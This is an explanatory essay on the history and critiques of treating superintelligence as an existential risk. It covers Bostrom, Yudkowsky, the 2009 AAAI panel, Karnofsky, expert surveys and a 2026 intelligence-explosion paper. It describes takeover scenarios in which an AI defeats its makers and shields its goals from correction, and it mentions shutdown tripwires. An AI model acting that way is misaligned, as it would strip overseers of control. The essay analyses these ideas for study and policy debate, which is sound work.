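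Bostrom's 2002 paper describes the self-improvement loop separately from the badly programmed machine, under "shrieks". In that scenario, an "upload", a computer copy of a human brain, makes itself ever smarter and might prevent anyone else from following. Bostrom had not yet made the intelligence explosion the main reason to fear a badly programmed machine.

Nick Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, and called this a subjective opinion. He did not derive the figure from estimates for each danger. He added that even a 1% probability would deserve serious attention because so much was at stake.

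People have learned to handle most dangers by trial and error. After a plague, a plane crash or a reactor accident, the survivors find the cause and change their behaviour. Bostrom argued that this can't work for existential risks, because after the first disaster there is either nobody left to learn or no way to recover. Institutions and instincts that developed through ordinary disasters may also be poor guides to such risks. In addition, safety from extinction benefits every country, including those that pay nothing towards it, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others.

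Some existential risks come in smaller versions. Small asteroids hit the Earth more often than large ones, and Bostrom noted that this helps people estimate the risk from the large ones. He thought most of the serious risks had no such precedent. For superintelligence, the closest equivalent would be a weaker AI system that fails in a similar way. Whether people see enough of these failures to estimate the risk depends on how gradual the takeoff is.

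### One percentage point against ten million years

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how much might be lost in an existential catastrophe. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them. If computers around the stars ran simulated human minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

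Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should accept long delays in technology to reduce existential risk, even though these numbers seem to favor developing it as fast as possible. Suppose the future will last a billion years and every year is equally valuable. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that value, and so, on average, would one percentage point of existential risk. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point. By the same arithmetic, waiting ten years for superintelligence would be worthwhile if the wait lowered the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

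A rule of thumb followed from this kind of reasoning. Bostrom had already proposed it in 2002 under the name "Maxipok": maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which appeared in a journal in 2013, made the rule central. It also used the much lower figure of 10 quadrillion future lives, which assumes that people never leave the Earth. Even so, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average:

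10,000,000,000,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 100,000,000

A charity that was certain to save a million lives would do only a hundredth as much good.

The calculation assumes that the value of a future grows with the number of good lives in it, that a life in the distant future counts about as much as one today, and that preventing a happy person from ever existing is a loss comparable to a death. It also assumes that a small chance of an enormous benefit is better than a guaranteed moderate one. Bostrom argued that some of these ethical assumptions could be relaxed, and that his conclusion would survive "some degree" of discounting for lives further in the future.

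The table shows roughly how long a delay would be worth accepting to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, under three views about whose lives count.

| Whose lives count | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Everyone who might live in the next billion years, equally | 10 million years |
| Everyone, but each year counts 1% less than the year before | About 1 year |
| Only people alive today, if superintelligence would prevent all further deaths | About 1 year |

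The last row uses figures from Bostrom's two papers. About 150,000 people died each day, or 55 million a year, and one percentage point of extinction risk in a population of six billion meant 60 million expected deaths. Bostrom accepted that anyone who cares mainly about existing people must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age while waiting. A disagreement about ethics can therefore change the acceptable delay by a factor of ten million, even when the facts and the machine are the same.

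Many philosophers reject the first row. Jan Narveson wrote that utilitarians favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) discusses Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. Leslie thought that theories which give no weight to merely possible people were a threat to human survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

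A less ambitious reply is that extinction would also kill everyone now alive. With eight billion people, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and under almost any moral view that is a good reason to act. But this reply abandons most of the reason for treating existential risk as a special category. If only people now alive matter, a catastrophe that kills 99% of them is nearly as bad as extinction, and governments should treat the two almost alike.

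### Yudkowsky changes sides

In 2000, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to help bring about superintelligence. Beard and Torres describe him as an early "singularitarian", someone who believed that the singularity was possible and good and that people should help make it happen. In essays from 2008, he recalled assuming that any sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it, which would make every other danger in the world a reason to build one sooner.

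Yudkowsky soon stopped relying on the assumption. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) treated a machine's good intentions as something its designers would have to put there. It was still written for people who wanted to build superintelligence, and it was praised by both Drexler and Goertzel, who later became a critic of the case for AI risk. Bostrom's 2002 paper cited it for further analysis of badly programmed superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's work contributed to the classification of superintelligence as an existential risk from the start.

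By the middle of 2006 Yudkowsky was using the category himself. In *Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists on AI and transhumanism, Yudkowsky (2006) announced drafts of two chapters under the heading "AI and existential risk; heuristics and biases". The chapters were for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković.

*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter by Yudkowsky (2008), put Good's intelligence explosion at the centre of the danger. Like Turing, Yudkowsky used the comparison of a nuclear pile. In the first pile, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced 1.0006 more on average. If each self-improvement similarly led to 1.0006 more, the process would keep growing, while at 0.9994 it would end after about 1,700 improvements on average. People watching an AI cross the threshold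 of 1 might get little warning, though the comparison gives no reason to think that real systems will cross it.

Yudkowsky also warned against overconfidence, writing in the draft that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it."

Where the argument appeared also mattered. The book had parts on risks from nature, such as asteroids, from unintended consequences, and from hostile acts, such as nuclear war. AI was in the second part, near pandemics and climate change. Readers who would never have opened a book about the singularity could therefore read about an intelligence explosion alongside dangers that scientists had studied for decades.

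Listing AI alongside asteroid impacts made the risk from AI look better supported than it was, because the evidence for the two was so different. Astronomers estimate that an asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years, which makes the chance in any century about 0.02%. No one could calculate a similar figure for an intelligence explosion, because there was no record of past ones. When editors include both subjects in the same book, it shows that they think both deserve attention, but not which is more likely.

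Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to bring superintelligence closer, but by 2010, according to him and his colleagues, its purpose was to make a catastrophic intelligence explosion less likely.

### Why the explosion fitted so well

Superintelligence meets the definition of an existential risk more easily than most other dangers. If a machine became powerful enough to defeat its makers and everyone who helped them, no country would be out of its reach, whereas a nuclear war might spare countries far from the fighting. The survivors of a pandemic could rebuild, but the damage done by such a machine would last if it protected its goals from change, as Bostrom and Omohundro expected. And if it improved from harmless to unstoppable in a few days, people would have no second chance to choose its goals.

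All three features come from earlier steps in the argument, about speed, power and goals, and the classification adds no evidence for them. After a gradual takeoff, the same machine might cause only a terrible but recoverable disaster, which would be "endurable" in Bostrom's grid.

Superintelligence fits the category of existential risk well partly because of how Bostrom defined the category. He cared about whether humanity would reach a posthuman future, and he regarded superintelligence as one of the main ways to get there. Because he based his definition on lost potential, it was always likely to give prominence to the technology that could most easily fulfil or destroy that potential.

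### A danger that was also a protection

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that "getting superintelligence early is desirable because it would help diminish other risks." It could advise governments and speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, so he thought it better for superintelligence to come first. Good had made a similar claim in 1965, that survival depends on building the machine early, but Bostrom named the dangers it would help with.

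This is in tension with the argument about ten million years. That argument gives almost no weight to lost time, but waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose that all other existential risks add up to 0.1 percentage points a year, and that a safe superintelligence would end them. Waiting ten years then adds about one percentage point of risk. The wait is still worthwhile if it allows researchers to cut the risk from superintelligence itself from 10% to 8%, but not if they can only cut it to 9.5%.

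Bostrom assumed that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what", because he thought it nearly impossible to ban a technology with large commercial value. If he was right, the remaining question is when to build superintelligence. But building it early helps only if it would be about as safe then as later. By 2002 hardly anyone had worked on making a superintelligence safe, so a few more decades of research might have been worth far more than a few decades of protection from nanotechnology that did not yet exist.

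### Can a tiny probability settle the matter?

Critics often object that numbers as large as 10 quadrillion, let alone 10^38, can justify almost anything, because multiplying them by any nonzero probability gives a result that outweighs every ordinary good cause. Philosophers call this problem "fanaticism". Nobody can measure whether a particular project lowers existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point or raises it by the same amount. If it raises the risk, the same calculation implies that the project does enormous harm.

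One answer is that the tiny figures describe how much one project might change the risk, not the risk itself, which Bostrom put at 25% or more in total. One vote likewise has a tiny chance of deciding an election that still matters. This is a fair answer for anyone with independent reasons to think the risk from superintelligence is at least a few per cent, but it doesn't help someone whose only reason to care is the size of the future.

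Another answer, which *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines, is to limit how valuable any future can be. The essay describes a future in which 100 billion people live free and happy lives, and suggests that no conceivable improvement would be worth a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of getting it. If that intuition is right, value doesn't keep rising in step with population. Suppose the best possible future is worth only as much as a trillion good lives today. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at most 10,000 lives, and the charity that saves a million would be the better choice. Preventing extinction would still be extremely important, but a tiny reduction in the risk would no longer automatically outweigh other ways of doing good.

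### Whose idea of potential?

Existential risk is defined in terms of humanity's potential, so someone has to decide what that potential is. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the field had tied itself to one answer, which they called the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, a utilitarianism that seeks the greatest total well-being, and "strong longtermism", the view that effects on the far future often matter most. They cited a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They accepted that an unpopular view may be true, but thought it risky to let one small group's values determine which dangers humanity should fear.

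Cremer and Kemp's best example is stagnation. Bostrom's 2013 paper counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a future in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree, and they seem right.

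Beard and Torres add that much of the danger comes from the technologies that transhumanists need for the future they want. If failing to build those technologies also counts as a catastrophe, the framework always includes a reason to keep developing them. For example, a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would remove the risk of a badly programmed machine, but if people could not reach technological maturity without superintelligence, the ban would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

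Ord tries to keep the definition neutral. He defines humanity's potential as the whole range of futures open to it, and proposes that people first make themselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to decide which future they want. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which risks threaten our potential without some idea of which futures are good. They point out that a transhumanist would see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone else would see faster progress as one.

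The reply is less convincing about extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction whatever else they value, and they recommend studying it separately from the question of which societies are best. A superintelligence that killed everyone would be just as catastrophic under their scheme. Their criticism applies mainly to the shrieks, such as a comfortable world whose inhabitants can never again change the goals of the machines that run it. Whether such a world has lost most of its potential depends on what one thinks the purpose of human life is.

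They also object to how researchers rank the dangers. They think AI often comes above climate change partly because researchers can tell a more complete story about how it would kill everyone, and nobody can yet rule that story out. They would rather ask how much each development adds to the overall chance of extinction, including indirectly. The question is sensible, but answering it for superintelligence would still require judging the same uncertain claims about speed, power and goals.

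More recently, MacAskill and Assadi (2026), who share the concern for the far future, argue in *Against Maxipok* that the maxipok rule works only if nearly all likely futures are either excellent or close to worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make every later year 5% less valuable. The future would be worth 95% of its full value with the government and 99% on average without it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because the rule takes into account only whether a catastrophe happens.

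Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. They do in the classic intelligence explosion, because a single machine either gets the right goals or keeps the wrong ones for ever. If many companies and governments shape the transition over several years, however, there could be a wide range of permanent outcomes between these extremes, and an effort that prevented no catastrophe might still improve everything that came afterwards.

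## Why did the classification gain a following between 2009 and 2014?

In 2008 and 2009, a panel of leading AI researchers discussed the intelligence explosion and came away mostly unconvinced. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had set up the panel as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body. Horvitz had known Good, who called his own speculations "partly baked ideas". *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a magazine profile of Bostrom, quotes Horvitz as saying that people outside the field had begun to treat Good's paper as a kind of Bible. Horvitz thought AI researchers should look into the idea themselves, even if it seemed crazy to them.

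Over the next six years, the response to the argument changed much more than the argument itself. By the end of that period, Horvitz had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI safe, and Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all warned about the danger.

### The sceptical panel

The AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" of public anxiety about AI. Its members talked by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering. One group studied the long-term fears, another studied nearer-term problems such as criminal uses of AI, and a third studied law and ethics.

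In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. The long-term group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman gave few of those reasons, though they mentioned that AI researchers were open about finding their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

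The panel still generally supported research on how to verify what a complex system might do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". David McAllester, who led the long-term group, later told Khatchadourian that it would feel like hubris to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years. Selman remembered the members as more relaxed, finding the topic interesting but academic because "it's not going to happen."

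A 1% chance of disaster within fifty years is low by most standards, and the panel treated low odds as a reason to reassure people. In Bostrom's framework, that chance would justify a major research effort. The interim report does not mention existential risk, so its readers had no reason to ask whether "unlikely" was good enough. The panel and Bostrom might have disagreed less about the odds than about what odds people should accept.

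AI researchers had once been less calm. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the AI pioneer Donald Michie's 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Michie's account is too brief to be strong evidence, but it suggests that some of the calm in 2009 came from decades of slow progress.

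### From mailing lists to universities

When the panel met, only two organisations of any size worked mainly on such dangers. The Singularity Institute had grown out of online discussions. In 2006 it received $100,000 from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and began holding an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 with money from the futurist James Martin, had the advantage of being part of Oxford University.

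Chalmers's 2010 paper gave philosophers a formal argument to attack in a journal, and many did. The Singularity Institute also began to write more for academics. By March 2012 it had more peer-reviewed publications due that year than it had produced in the previous eleven years.

In 2012 the academic publisher Springer brought out *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection that included Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter making the Institute's case. It also reprinted the sceptical panel's findings as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). A comment printed with the report contrasted the singularity with climate change and predicted that more and more people would take part in the endeavour, "mostly for happy reasons". So the book made the intelligence explosion a more respectable academic subject without requiring readers to accept that it was dangerous.

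The Cambridge centre began with a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011. The philosopher Huw Price shared the taxi with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and asked what he did. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the risk from AI more seriously. Price recalled in CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Each causes very roughly a fifth of deaths in rich countries, so Tallinn's estimate was far higher than anything the AAAI panel had in mind.

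Price and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with the astronomer Martin Rees, who had already written a book about threats to civilisation. They announced it in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. In the University of Cambridge announcement, one of the founders hoped to give such dangers the "academic respectability that they deserve". Tallinn helped fund both the centre and the Singularity Institute.

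These organisations made it possible to work on existential risk for a living. But researchers at a centre that exists to study a danger have a reason to keep finding it serious, and people who think the danger is imaginary rarely apply for jobs there. Even so, researchers at such centres sometimes conclude that a risk is small. Khatchadourian reports that a fellow at Bostrom's institute studied whether ordinary matter might turn into dark matter in a runaway process, and found it highly unlikely.

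### A donor says no

Karnofsky first met supporters of the Singularity Institute in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think the Institute was a good place to give money.

Tallinn tried to change Karnofsky's mind the following year, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) put online. Tallinn valued the Institute as a place to discuss and spread its ideas, and hoped it would develop tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began behaving abnormally. He admitted that it was hard to assess their value so far in advance. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern.

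In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his objections at length. One was that powerful AI could be a tool rather than an agent. Another concerned the Institute's plan to work out a theory of "Friendly" goals and then build a machine with those goals. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the machine on, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory and found no mistake. His reason was that nobody would have tested the theory by experiment, and a small error could be fatal.

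This objection was to the proposed solution, and if it was right, a superintelligent agent was even more dangerous than the Institute believed. Karnofsky also called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for donors. But he rejected the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation, and noted that prominent people at the Institute rejected it too.

He also complained that the organisation had few impressive achievements or endorsements, and he thought donors would probably help its mission more by withholding their money. Muehlhauser, by then its director, replied that the complaints were generally either correct or had not yet received a clear written answer.

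Karnofsky's argument rested on an inference from silence. He assumed that an important question would have qualified experts, and that computer scientists ignored the Institute because they knew of a strong counterargument. His best guess was that the counterargument had something to do with tools and agents.

### Asking the experts

Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, sending a short questionnaire to four groups. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked when such a machine would exist, how soon a machine that greatly surpassed people would follow, and whether the long-run effect on humanity would be good or bad.

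| Group | Replies | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
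| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

The median respondent gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. Few expected a fast takeoff. The median estimate was a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years.

The figure of 31% is an average of probabilities, though people often misread it as the share of experts who expected a bad outcome. If half of them had answered 0% and the other half 62%, the average would be the same. The figure includes 18% for the worst option, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The question was about the long-run effects of machines that match people at most jobs and did not mention an intelligence explosion, so someone who feared mass unemployment or a war fought with AI could also have given a high number.

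About two-thirds of the replies came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, where people were unusually interested in general AI or its philosophy. The 55 respondents in the other two groups estimated, on average, only about a 7% chance of existential catastrophe and about a 20% chance of any bad outcome. Those groups also had the lowest response rates, and people who found the questionnaire silly may have ignored it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer because he considered it "biased" and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered, too few to show whether the people who ignored the questionnaire held different views.

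The survey therefore can't show what most AI researchers thought, but some of the most-cited people in the field were willing to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe, and their estimate was not close to zero. This was useful evidence against the claim that nobody with technical knowledge took the danger seriously. Even 7% is much higher than the panel implied when it described the likelihood as low.

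### The year of the warnings

In 2013 Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, published *Our Final Invention*. The title comes from Good's remark about the last invention people would ever need to make. The book introduced general readers to Good's later fear of extinction.

Far better-known scientists followed in 2014. On 1 May, the British newspaper *The Independent* published an article by Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" but might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. Russell, the only one of the four who worked on AI, had co-written the field's standard textbook.

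Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out two months later. Around the time of the Asilomar meeting, he had been writing a book about all existential risks, but the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own. It compares humanity before an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb. Bostrom also admits that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and adds in a note that he doesn't know which ones.

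The book became a bestseller. Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Gates recommended it as well. Many AI researchers were unmoved. Oren Etzioni, who had been on the AAAI panel, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Etzioni's disagreement with Bostrom was narrower than those remarks suggest. He conceded that the field would one day have to face the questions Bostrom raised, and said that much of the dispute was about time scale. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford likewise thought it ridiculous to discuss these questions so early because AI was "eons away". In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent debates about the future of AI are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, rather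 than factual disagreements about the technology. That fits the 2014 debate quite well, since Bostrom and Etzioni could look at the same programs and draw opposite conclusions about when to start work on the questions.

Russell answered the point about time with a story about nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and, on a walk, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about how far away a technology is. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because people forget the impossible-sounding inventions that never arrived.

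In January 2015 Tegmark's new Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped found, brought AI researchers together with people worried about AI at a meeting in Puerto Rico. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. The meeting led to the open letter that Horvitz and Selman signed, which called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Musk then gave $10 million for grants. Few readers could have objected to the letter, and signing it did not commit anyone to Bostrom's view of superintelligence.

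### Why the donor changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his change of view in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he by then led. He had skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and found its message very similar to the Singularity Institute's long-standing one, though clearer and more careful. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or ridicule the book.

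Several things surprised Karnofsky. Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher using his own argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that much of the book was new to their colleagues. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he had begun to suspect that AI researchers had not thought about the question or were afraid of seeming unserious. Reports from Puerto Rico convinced him that the strong counterargument he had imagined did not exist.

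Karnofsky was reasonable both to make his original inference and to give it up when no strong counterargument appeared. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that experts have a strong counterargument, and an 80% chance that, if they do, a bestselling book will provoke them into publishing it. If the book comes out and they publish none, the chance that they have one falls to about 44%.

But he also judged whether a criticism was strong, and his standards had shifted. He had come to trust the effective altruists more. Their movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and it included many of the people who had been pressing the issue on him. He also concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so nobody had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom and the Institute's staff. That may have been true, but it meant that few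 independent experts could tell him if he was wrong.

In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would place a larger "bet" on AI risk that year than on any of its other causes, though it would not necessarily spend the most money there.

### Which explanations fit the dates?

The order of events rules out some explanations for some parts of the story.

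| Possible cause | When it became important | What came too early for it to explain |
|---|---|---|
| A network of transhumanists | 1990s | Nothing in this period |
| Specialised institutes and donors | From 2000 | Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's first interest in superintelligence |
| Effective altruism | Took its name in 2011 | The 2002 classification and the first two institutes |
| Deep learning | Late 2012 | All of the above, and the plan for the Cambridge centre |
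| Famous supporters | 2014 | Nearly everything except the publicity |

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Its breakthrough came in the autumn of 2012, when a network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The breakthrough cannot explain where the classification came from, because Bostrom had classed badly programmed superintelligence as an existential risk ten years earlier. It also had little to do with the first universities' interest. Even in Müller and Bostrom's survey, more respondents expected cognitive science (48%) than neural networks (40%) to contribute to human-level machines.

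Progress in deep learning can explain much of the classification's later spread. The sceptics had relied heavily on AI being far away, and deep learning weakened that argument. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said that it would take at least another twenty years of basic research before machines could describe what was in a picture. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw, but after a few such surprises it was harder to be confident about what machines would be unable to do. The new methods also undermined one of Karnofsky's assumptions, that people would be able to see how an AI system reached its conclusions.

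Deep learning gave people a reason to ask sooner whether superintelligence would have dangerous goals and whether improvement would be explosive, but none of this was evidence that either was true.

Better writing may have helped the classification gain a following. In 2012 Karnofsky had found the Institute's case too vague to refute. Bostrom then set it out carefully in *Superintelligence*, which gave critics specific claims to answer and let anyone judge how well they answered them. Better arguments explain less than one might expect, because Karnofsky and Khatchadourian both thought the book mainly put existing ideas in order.

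Famous supporters brought press coverage, but an earlier case suggests that fame alone was not enough. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. The article circulated widely, but many people dismissed Joy as a Luddite. At the time, convinced readers had almost nowhere to work on the problem or send money, and AI was not making striking progress, but both conditions had changed by 2014.

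Before 2014, effective altruism supplied sympathetic readers and useful contacts. Its main organisation in Oxford shared offices with Bostrom's institute. People who want to do the most good per pound are also likely to be impressed by Bostrom's calculations about future lives. The movement mattered most after 2014, when its donors began to fund research on a larger scale.

Other critics think the network is the main explanation. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that these movements share members, donors and a utopian ideal with roots in eugenics, and that fears of extinction distract from the harm AI companies already do. The writer and technologist Jaron Lanier had earlier complained more crudely to Khatchadourian that the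 whole debate was "really about religion".

In the 1990s, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Goertzel all took part in an email list for Extropians, libertarian transhumanists who hoped to abolish ageing and death. Tallinn later gave money or help to all three of the Singularity Institute, the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. A small group of friends can make an idea look more widely held than it is, because each new institute seems like independent confirmation.

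However, the network does not explain who became alarmed. The Extropians wanted superintelligence, and Yudkowsky had begun by trying to build it. Hanson rejected the idea of a sudden explosion, and Goertzel thought the dangers were exaggerated. The network also does not account well for Rees, who came to existential risk through other dangers, or for Russell, who had an established career in AI. And a belief that people acquire from their friends can still be true. Gebru and Torres give readers a reason to check the arguments more carefully, but not to reject them.

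Bostrom worried about distraction too. When Khatchadourian asked him about AI researchers' growing interest in privacy, unemployment and weapons, he said he feared it would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

The most plausible explanation combines several of these causes. Transhumanists supplied the idea and a few donors sustained it, while most AI researchers ignored it. Then a clear book appeared just as AI began to improve unexpectedly fast. It is hard to know how the book would have fared without deep learning, but the Institute's similar arguments had failed to persuade AI researchers before 2012.

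### Extinction in a single sentence

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, his fellow deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites the sentence in support of a much stronger view, that smarter-than-human AI would bring an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone developed it this decade. (MIRI is the Singularity Institute's later name.)

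The sentence does not mention superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, and it refers to extinction rather than existential risk. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it as easily as someone who feared a machine with the wrong goals. This made agreement easier, but it is impossible to tell from the signatures how many signers accepted Good's argument.

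AI researchers still disagreed about how close such machines were. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, the AAAI reported in March 2025 that 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. At that time, AI did far less of the leading companies' research than it does now.

The intelligence explosion returned to the centre of the discussion in September 2026, with a paper by more than twenty researchers. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the paper and lists Alan Chan, Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among its authors. Horvitz, who had reported his panel's scepticism seventeen years earlier, is also an author. All of them wrote in a personal capacity.

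The paper puts extinction in a wider context than Bostrom's 2002 list did. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the paper lists three main risks: AI might change the world faster than society can adapt, people might lose control of AI systems, and checks on power might weaken. Extinction is the extreme case of losing control. If a company or government used a lead in AI to dominate everyone else, that would be a different kind of disaster.

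Unlike Good, Chan and colleagues do not say that an explosion is certain. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists obstacles they acknowledge, including limited computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs. They argue that governments should still prepare for an explosion, because there may be no time to react once it starts.

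Their proposals fall into three groups. Governments should find out how far AI research is already automated, for example by placing auditors inside the leading companies. They should also develop ways to slow or stop an explosion, such as safety requirements, isolated computer networks for AI research, and international agreements that countries can verify. And they should prepare for the consequences with emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, mass unemployment and loss of control.

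The proposed auditors and emergency plans would be worth having even if progress stayed gradual. The proposed "speed limit" on the growth of AI capabilities is harder to put into practice because regulators would need an agreed measure of capability, and METR's estimates of the speed-up at a single company varied widely depending on the method.
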